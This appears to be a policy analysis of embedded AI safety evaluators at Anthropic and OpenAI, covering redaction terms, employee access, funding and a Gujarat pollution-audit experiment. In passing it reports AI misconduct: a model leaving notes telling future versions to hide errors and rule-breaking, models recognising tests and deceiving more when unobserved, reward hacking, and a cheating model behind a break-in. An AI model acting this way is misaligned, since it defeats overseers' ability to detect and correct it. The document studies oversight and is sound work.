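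### Trade secrets carried to rivals

Protecting trade secrets is the strongest reason to withhold information from evaluators themselves, because many of them work with several developers. An evaluator who has spent months at Anthropic could help OpenAI just by knowing which ideas worked. This is why Anthropic withholds its model architectures from METR by default, though Clubic reports that the company will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

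One of two precautions under discussion, according to Reuters' sources, was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Applying this to whole organisations would have serious drawbacks. METR was also among the four evaluators OpenAI chose in November, so it would have had to pick one company, and neither company's evaluators could have compared it with its rival. Anthropic's arrangement is narrower because it separates people instead of organisations. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

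The other precaution was to have the company's employees watch the evaluators. This makes sense in a server room, where it might stop somebody from photographing a screen, but very little sense in an interview, because staff would be less likely to speak freely with a colleague from security in the room.

Another possibility is a cooling-off period, in which an evaluator who leaves one developer must wait before working on a rival. This would protect secrets that lose their value within months, but it would require more evaluators, who are scarce. Suppose five developers each want six evaluators at all times, and each evaluator works four months and then waits six. Each person is available four months in every ten, so filling the 30 posts takes 75 people. Evaluators could avoid the wait by staying at the same company longer, but they might then grow too close to the people they are supposed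 to examine.

### Share offerings and embarrassment

Anthropic's planned share offering gives it a legitimate reason to be careful about timing. An evaluator who learns that a model has failed an important test knows something that could affect the share price, and companies have to watch what they say to investors around an offering. Anthropic can address these concerns without hiding the result from evaluators. A contract can forbid them to trade in the shares or pass on what they know, and they can publish to everyone at once. If anything, people about to buy shares in a company have a better claim than usual to hear about serious problems with its main product.

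Anthropic let one awkward report appear before its offering. On 5 November METR published an analysis concluding that the pace of the company's AI development had roughly doubled in a year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted the contrast with Amodei's request that the industry slow down. A company that put its image first might have tried to delay the report. But investors may welcome faster research, so publication probably hurt Anthropic less than the headline suggests.

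Embarrassment alone doesn't justify secrecy, as Amodei accepts in his essay. A company that thinks a criticism is unfair can publish its reply next to the report. But an embarrassing passage may also contain a trade secret, and a company that wants to hide the embarrassing result can then truthfully give the trade secret as its reason.

### When evidence of risk is also a trade secret

This overlap is common because a model's danger depends partly on how the company built it, which is also what its competitors most want to know. A person with experience of earlier dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that the overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

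METR's report on Anthropic's pace is an example. The company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, then redacted much of what explained the speed-up. The explanation matters for safety. If progress doubled because Anthropic bought more chips, it should slow when the company can't get any more. If it doubled because AI systems were doing more of the research, it could keep accelerating, since each new model would help build the next one faster. But a rival that learned which changes had worked could copy them.

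Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could also give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check. His roadmap argument is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any finding that was valuable to competitors, so an outsider can't tell from it whether Anthropic was protecting the public, its lead or both.

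A company can often keep a method secret and still publish its effect. If an evaluator finds that a new training technique makes a model twice as likely to conceal its reasoning, the report can give the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence but leave out the technique. That gives readers what they need to know about the risk while revealing little that would help rivals. The public could still read in METR's report on Anthropic that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that development might accelerate further.

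Sometimes even a report's conclusion could help a company's competitors. If the report said that a single change accounted for most of the company's progress, competitors would know that such a change existed and was worth looking for. In such cases, the public may have to accept a vaguer statement. That is tolerable only if the evaluator has seen the full evidence, because otherwise nobody outside the company can vouch for the conclusion.

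METR and Anthropic had already tried this in reviews of the company's risk reports. METR read five passages that the public couldn't when it reviewed one section of the February 2026 report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It also assessed that report's redactions, including how much they covered and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them.

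Disclosing redactions helps readers even if they never learn what was redacted. In the earlier example of ten evaluations, the company blocked two of the three alarming ones. If the evaluators could announce that the company had blocked two conclusions, readers would know that between one and three of the ten results were alarming. They would also have a reason to ask about the missing two.

Under Anthropic's terms, METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified, but Anthropic still decides whether it stays. If they disagree, the public can't judge who is right, because it can't read the redacted passage. An arbiter employed by neither side and allowed to read the passage could settle such disputes without making it public.

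## The terms OpenAI agreed with four embedded evaluators

On 16 November 2026, a month after METR started work inside Anthropic, OpenAI announced that four organisations would assess its models from inside the company. METR and Apollo Research had both tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability and has its own software for analysing models' internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them pilot assessors, and each has different terms.

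| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question examined | Do models covertly work against OpenAI's control, and would anyone notice? | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its own tests missed? (A test of its monitors is also planned) | How good are OpenAI's internal alignment tests? | What is going wrong inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix it? |
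| Length and staff | Four months, six people | Not reported | Six weeks from early December; number of people not reported | Not reported |
| Models and records | Selected models, some unreleased; training checkpoints, code and data; flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts | "Deep access", not defined |
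| Contact with employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not reported | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers; terms not reported |
| Payment | Not reported | Not reported; METR's policy is to take no fee | None, apart from computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |
| Approval of staff | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI approves each person | Not reported |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
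| What it may publish | Two reports, with limits on what employees told it | Its findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only | Some findings as the work goes on |

Some of the gaps may be ordinary terms that nobody has made public. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams "in many cases", so Transluce is probably not the only evaluator with that condition.

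### What each evaluator will look for

Apollo will look for what it calls subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives an example from OpenAI's published findings. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and rule-breaking from the user.

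OpenAI and Apollo have set out four claims for Apollo to check: that training didn't reward subversion, that models don't attempt it in demanding tests, that they haven't attempted it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it. This is a sensible approach because definite claims can be shown to be false. A single clear case in the records would disprove the third claim, but confirming it is much harder because Apollo can examine only the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, though it has promised not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.

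Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests more than its models. OpenAI relies on internal evaluations to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and if those evaluations are weak, a dangerous model can pass them. Transluce will also read the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because the behaviour of new models is harder to predict than that of aircraft or reactors. Transluce may therefore be reviewing documents that OpenAI considers unfinished.

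Of the four evaluators, METR has the most freedom within its subject. It can set its own priorities, run its own experiments and change direction as it learns more, as long as it stays within the agreed access and the training run OpenAI chose. That run is the largest OpenAI has done, so the company can't easily have picked it for showing few problems. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. According to Mother Jones, METR had said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

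### Why Goodfire's work isn't an audit

Goodfire's researchers will use its software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use the findings to make its models safer, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

An audit checks a claim, and OpenAI hasn't named one for Goodfire to confirm or refute. If Goodfire helps repair a model, it also can't assess the result independently, because it would be judging its own work. An accountant who sorts out a company's bookkeeping does useful work, but shareholders would want someone else to sign off the accounts.

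The Information, cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners may still want to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

This doesn't make Goodfire's work less useful. It may reduce more risk than the other three evaluators' work, because Goodfire can find a problem while there is still time to change the training. But only three of the four organisations' assessments of OpenAI count as independent.

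### What OpenAI can remove, and what evaluators can say about it

Apollo and Transluce both write their own conclusions. OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask for cuts. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable.

That rule protects conclusions better than evidence. Suppose Apollo concludes, based on ten transcripts, that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Eight of the transcripts reveal how OpenAI scores its models, so OpenAI has them removed. Apollo can still publish the conclusion, but readers see only two transcripts and may reasonably think the case is weak. OpenAI would have kept to the agreement while leaving its critics with much less evidence.

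Apollo addresses this with what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its own work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. In the example, Apollo could say that OpenAI had removed evidence and that readers therefore couldn't fully judge the conclusion. Apollo's two reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

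Transluce has gone further by saying in advance what it will disclose. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can request more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a published standard for external evaluations.

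This is a large improvement on OpenAI's contracts of a year earlier, which made their own terms confidential. Under those contracts, an evaluator might have been unable to tell readers why its report was thin.

Disclosure also makes refusing a request riskier for the company. If Transluce asks for ten sets of records and OpenAI declines three unrelated ones, readers will probably attribute this to ordinary caution. But if all three concern the same training run, journalists and legislators will want to know what happened in that run. OpenAI can predict this, so it has a reason to refuse only when it has an explanation it is willing to defend.

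The right is limited, because knowing that OpenAI withheld a file doesn't tell anyone what was in it, and evaluators may be reluctant to complain. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Apollo hopes for broader access, so both evaluators have something to lose, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. Transluce has reduced the temptation to stay quiet by promising to publish a list of its requests, since people would notice if the list didn't appear.

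Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company. If that process fails, Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The published terms of METR's work at Anthropic include no such body, and Anthropic makes the final decision on disputed redactions. The Safety and Security Committee is still part of OpenAI's own structure, however, and Transluce doesn't say whether the committee can order the company to restore a passage.

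### Results on models the public can't use

Transluce's agreement says it will test at least one internal-only model, meaning one that OpenAI uses itself but hasn't released. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, which is the agreement's most restrictive term. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

OpenAI has some reason to be cautious, since results about an unreleased model can reveal what the company is about to sell and how far ahead of its rivals it is. But the agreement already lets OpenAI ask for cuts to any non-public information, which would cover most such details. Under a blanket ban, OpenAI never has to justify a particular cut, and Transluce can't publish even a general conclusion that reveals none of them.

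The ban would also have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce had tested that model under these terms in the spring of 2026 and found that it cheated, Transluce could have told the committee but not Hugging Face.

An invented example shows where a finding would go. Suppose OpenAI's standard test finds that an unreleased model deceives its user in 2% of tasks. Transluce reads the model's chain of thought and notices that the model often recognises the test. Transluce then uses its own tools to run the model on tasks that look less like a test, and finds deception in 15% of them. It asks for training records that might explain the behaviour, but OpenAI refuses.

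The committee would see both figures, the evidence for them and the effect of the missing records. It could ask OpenAI's executives why their test had failed and whether they still planned to release the model. It may have real power to act on their answers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's change of corporate structure, says safety and security decisions are the one narrow area in which the non-profit kept full control. But Transluce's published terms don't require the committee to reply, act or tell anyone else.

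The public would learn much less. Transluce could repeat the comparison on a released model and publish the result. Suppose it found deception in 5% of tasks and OpenAI's test found 3%. Every sentence in the report would be accurate, but readers would think the test understates deception by less than half, when on the newest model the true rate is more than seven times the official one.

Careful readers would know something was missing, because Transluce announced beforehand that it would test an internal-only model. Transluce could also say that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions. But it would have to leave out results about that model whether they were good or bad, so readers couldn't tell from the omission which they were. The ban might lapse if OpenAI later released the model, though Transluce doesn't say that it would.

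A regulator would start with the same public report. Transluce mentions no right or duty to take its findings to a government agency. OpenAI might have its own legal duties. In its governance framework for Californian and European law, OpenAI says its process for assessing the gravest risks covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might evade human oversight. A deceptive model could fall into the second group, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did. Assessing a risk under the framework also doesn't by itself mean sending Transluce's findings to the authorities.

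A regulator could also hear from an OpenAI employee. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns states that employees have the right to report to government agencies, including the office of California's attorney general. A regulator could also ask for such findings itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI around the time of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state's lawyers might therefore try to obtain the findings through the courts, though they would be more likely to succeed if they knew what to ask for.

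The simplest fix would be to let Transluce publish a short conclusion about an internal-only model, while keeping the figures and the model's name confidential. Transluce could say, for example, that OpenAI's test seriously understated the model's tendency to deceive. A rival would gain almost nothing from that. OpenAI could also agree to send the committee's copy to a regulator that can keep it confidential.

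### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This clause has a reasonable purpose. An engineer may misremember a date or describe a plan that the company later dropped, and an evaluator shouldn't publish a casual remark as fact. A formal statement is also more useful to the public than gossip, because the company will be embarrassed if it turns out to be false.

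It works well for technical facts. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in October, OpenAI can confirm this from its logs, or Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records. It works badly when the employee is describing a failure by the people who would have to approve the attestation. Two employees reportedly warned executives before the Hugging Face break-in. If they had told Apollo about the warning under the present terms, Apollo would have needed either a written record of it or OpenAI's agreement that it had happened. Without either, Apollo could have told readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something an employee said.

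Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, so if it asks the company to confirm a warning that four people knew about, and only one of them is authorised, the executives can guess who talked. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, adds that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee worried about retaliation is unlikely to accept that, particularly after the October dismissals.

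OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't yet approved, and UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest names. This should help Apollo reach a specialist it already knows it needs, but it helps much less with hearing from people Apollo doesn't know about.

The terms for the other evaluators are harder to establish. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI says it offers discussions with its researchers and engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones says Transluce can talk to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance, but Transluce's own account of its access doesn't mention interviews.

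### How this compares with employee-level access

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Its staff will see information that outside evaluators haven't generally had before, but OpenAI will select which parts they see.

Von Arx pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. She also criticised the narrow scope of the assessments and the need for pre-approved contacts, since employees can tell an evaluator what it has missed. Internal messages can also show this. For example, they might show that half the team thinks a monitor is broken, when the monitoring report covers only what the monitor caught.

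OpenAI has serious reasons to keep outsiders out of Slack, where the messages presumably include trade secrets, personnel matters and legal advice that nobody could separate in advance. But security doesn't require a choice between full access and none. OpenAI could let evaluators search the channels of the teams they are assessing, or have its staff run searches the evaluators choose and report how many messages they withheld.

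Anthropic's staff can share information with METR's embedded team unless it falls into an excluded category, whereas OpenAI's evaluators get a list of what they may see and have to ask for anything else. If an engineer mentions incident records that nobody had told the evaluators about, METR's team at Anthropic should normally be able to look at them. Transluce's team at OpenAI would have to request them and might spend part of its six weeks waiting for an answer.

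Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce has editorial control of its report and can appeal to a board committee, which is better than what evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier get. But Anthropic gave at least one evaluator roughly what Amodei had promised, and OpenAI had not yet done so for any evaluator.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. He has an obvious grievance, but others without one reached a similar view. One of them, thezvi, noticed that OpenAI had presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

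Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, answered that the evaluators have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. An evaluator checking four specific claims doesn't need all of the company's files. This argument is good when applied to Apollo's technical questions, but weaker for problems that nobody has yet turned into a claim. Finding such problems was the main reason for putting evaluators inside companies.

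Apollo Research's position is a little awkward too. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the deal, argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo then accepted less than it had asked for and called the pilot an ambitious first step. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because six people with four months and unreleased models can learn a lot that nobody outside OpenAI knew before, and turning the offer down would have produced no report. But accepting it also lets OpenAI say that it has embedded evaluators.

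OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. The industry had not agreed on a standard, but there were detailed proposals. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. Transluce has a way to escalate concerns, but its six-week pilot isn't continuous. Apollo's two reports from four months of work would roughly match the quarterly pace if OpenAI kept renewing the arrangement. OpenAI also fell short of a standard that Altman himself had set, and the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain that.

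Starting with small pilots is still a normal way to introduce something new, especially soon after a leak inquiry. But a company that wanted only the appearance of scrutiny would also start with small pilots, choose the contacts and keep results about its newest models out of public reports. If OpenAI is being cautious rather than seeking only that appearance, Transluce's second assessment in early 2027 should come with the broader and deeper access that both sides say they intend. Outsiders will be able to compare that access with Transluce's published list of requests and refusals.

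## A field experiment on who pays the auditor

OpenAI chose its four embedded evaluators itself, and Anthropic pays Accenture, a business partner, to examine its models. Auditors may go easy on clients who choose and pay them, but this is hard to prove because outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained. Pollution is an exception, since someone else can measure it again at the same factory. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used such repeat measurements to test an audit system in the Indian state of Gujarat.

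### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

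On paper, this system had safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors probably charged less because they often skipped measurements and made up the numbers. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

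### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report concluded. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

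In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy, measured by how close their readings came to the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention, when only 19% were really in that range.

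Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Under the new system the rate was 23 percentage points lower, at about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining it.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, gives this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings,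 the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants did nearly all of the cleaning up. They probably responded most to honest audits because they had the most to fear from the regulator. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

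### Why the changes are hard to separate

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests it made auditors more honest. But the researchers didn't choose at random who got the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the increase.

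Some parts of the package probably wouldn't work alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor earns a fee of 100. If an honest report that the plant is over the limit brings a 60% chance of losing next year's fee, honesty costs the auditor 60 on average. If a false report brings a 5% chance of a penalty of 200, lying costs only 10. Random assignment cuts the cost of honesty to zero, because the plant can no longer choose someone else. Repeat measurements that catch 20% of false reports raise the cost of lying to 40, but without random assignment that is still less than the cost of honesty.

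Random assignment doesn't seem to be enough by itself in this example. With it, reporting honestly costs nothing and lying costs 10, but an honest auditor also has to take the samples and pay a laboratory to analyse them, which the table assumes costs 20 more than making up the numbers.

| System | Cost of an honest bad report | Cost of a false report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant chooses, few checks | 60 + 20 = 80 | 10 | Lying, by 70 |
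| Random assignment only | 0 + 20 = 20 | 10 | Lying, by 10 |
| Repeat measurements only | 60 + 20 = 80 | 40 | Lying, by 40 |
| Both | 0 + 20 = 20 | 40 | Honesty, by 20 |

Neither change is enough alone, but together they make honesty the cheaper choice for the auditor. A plant could still bribe the auditor, but it would now have to offer more than 20. Duflo and colleagues give roughly this explanation for their package, and for setting the fee high enough to cover the real cost of the work.

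Gujarat adopted a version of the new system across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* names two of the tested changes, random assignment and a second check on auditors' work. Software now picks the auditor and the price is fixed, so plants still pay but can't use the money to reward a lenient auditor. As in the example, the source of the fee matters only if the plant can take the fee away.

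### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The best-known corporate case is the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recount that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also checking its accounts, and that it ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. The consulting work raised the amount Andersen could lose by being honest. In the example, if an auditor risks a further 100 in consulting fees, the expected cost of an honest report doubles from 60 to 120.

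The American rules that followed dealt with two parts of this calculation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit body to oversee the auditors of public companies, with the power to investigate and fine them and to decide who may do the work. That made dishonesty riskier. The act and the stock market regulator's 2003 rules also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, which reduced the amount at stake. Three former heads of the regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly as well, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still chose and paid their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues said they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

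Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is a side business of the kind that the American rules tried to limit.

### When access replaces the fee

An AI evaluator that refuses all payment, as METR does, can still depend on the company it examines for permission to study the next unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can put evaluators under unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might lead the company to deny them access.

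The earlier calculation also applies when an evaluator risks losing access instead of a fee. If it values its next invitation at 100, and an honest but damaging report brings a 60% chance of losing that invitation, the expected loss from honesty is again 60. Access could easily be worth more to a non-profit that exists to study frontier models, because it can't replace that access with a client in another industry.

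AEF-1, the standard that Transluce will use to document its working conditions at OpenAI, doesn't solve this problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report because he wants a job at the company and fears that it won't invite him back. None of the specific questions on AEF-1's checklist would reveal either motive. One covers whether evaluators also work for the developer, but none covers whether they have recently left it or hope to join it. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the people who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed this itself, but still answered "No" to the checklist question. Scientific journals are often stricter, and one that he cites counts any competing interest from the previous four years.

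Evaluators can also have ties to a developer's competitors. OpenAI has brought in Goodfire to study its training, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman finds no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but Anthropic still owns part of the company if it has kept its shares.

Still, access probably gives an AI developer less power over a well-known evaluator than fees gave a plant in Gujarat. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, so a plant could replace a strict auditor without anyone noticing. If Anthropic stopped inviting METR, the press would report it. That publicity should keep the chance of losing access below 60%, at least for the most prominent evaluators. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with few competitors, but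 they add that, judging by recent American experience, this isn't enough without a regulator.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That goes too far, because Anthropic can't take back a report METR has already published. Gyges makes a stronger case about personal ties, which wouldn't be affected by a change in who pays the evaluator. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

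### Nothing to measure twice

The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because everyone agreed on what to measure. The legal limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges used the same methods as the auditors. If an auditor reported 140 and the college found 300 a week later, the regulator had good reason to be suspicious, especially if the same auditor's readings were too low at several plants.

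AI evaluators have no such standard. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't specify what a model would have to do to fail. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Two honest evaluators could therefore report very different results for the same model. Bonuses for matching a second evaluator's result would partly reward evaluators for guessing which method the other would use.

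Some claims about AI are easier to check. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same checkpoint, with the same software and scoring rules. It could also use the company's logs to check a claim that a monitor was running. These checks would catch invented results and careless work, but not an evaluator who asked only easy questions. In Gujarat, the rules specified which pollutants to measure, so an auditor couldn't make a plant look better by measuring only harmless ones.

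Both kinds of audit have trouble with subjects that behave differently during an inspection. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day, which is one reason to make the second visit a surprise. AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so even a surprise visit to the company may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

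### Who else could pay

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that how to fund embedded evaluators was still undecided in October 2026. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer but don't recommend any yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

| Who pays | Who would normally choose the evaluator | Whom the evaluator might not want to upset |
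|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A pooled levy on developers | The fund | The fund's managers, and the developers as a group |
| The government | A public agency | The politicians who set the budget |
| Philanthropists | The developer, which decides whom to let in | The donors and the developer |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them between companies after a set period. A developer could not then punish a critical evaluator by withholding its fee. But if the levy were voluntary,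 developers could all stop contributing if they disliked strict evaluations. A compulsory levy would be safer, though someone would still have to keep the industry from influencing the fund's managers.

Public money doesn't depend on the industry's goodwill, and a government can change the law to require access. METR already gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. But governments have their own interests. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals may not welcome a report that one of their models is dangerous, and a new government can cut the budget.

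Philanthropy is the main current alternative. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small for a large system of assessments, although the commitments METR announced in August 2026 exceed what their levy would have collected from any one company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for environmental inspectors in this way.

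The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, but it is less clear which way the money would bias an evaluator. A donor with shares in an AI company could lose money from a damning report. But many of these charities support the work because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a reassuring report might disappoint them more. Other critics do accuse evaluators of leaning toward alarm. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes complaints about evaluators' close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good.

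Insurers have a commercial reason to want accurate reports, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover. But a serious AI accident could affect customers all over the world at once, which makes the risk hard to insure. An insurer would also have little reason to pay for research into harms that nobody could claim for.

None of these funding sources would by itself protect an evaluator's access. If a fund paid METR but OpenAI could still refuse to have it back, METR would have the same reason as before to be careful about what it wrote. Removing that reason would require someone other than the developer to assign the evaluator, and the developer to admit whoever was assigned. Gujarat could do this because the law already required its plants to have an audit.

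Assignment would be harder in AI, where there are few evaluators and most of them specialise. A purely random draw might send biosecurity experts to look for deception, so it would have to be limited to evaluators with the right skills. Developers would also need a way to object to an evaluator who was working closely with a rival, but with a limit on the number of objections so that they couldn't reject every strict evaluator. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex businesses that take an auditor a long time to learn. Longer assignments would suit frontier developers and give employees time to get to know the evaluators before deciding whether to trust them.

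## A scale for audits, and how far the supply of auditors has grown

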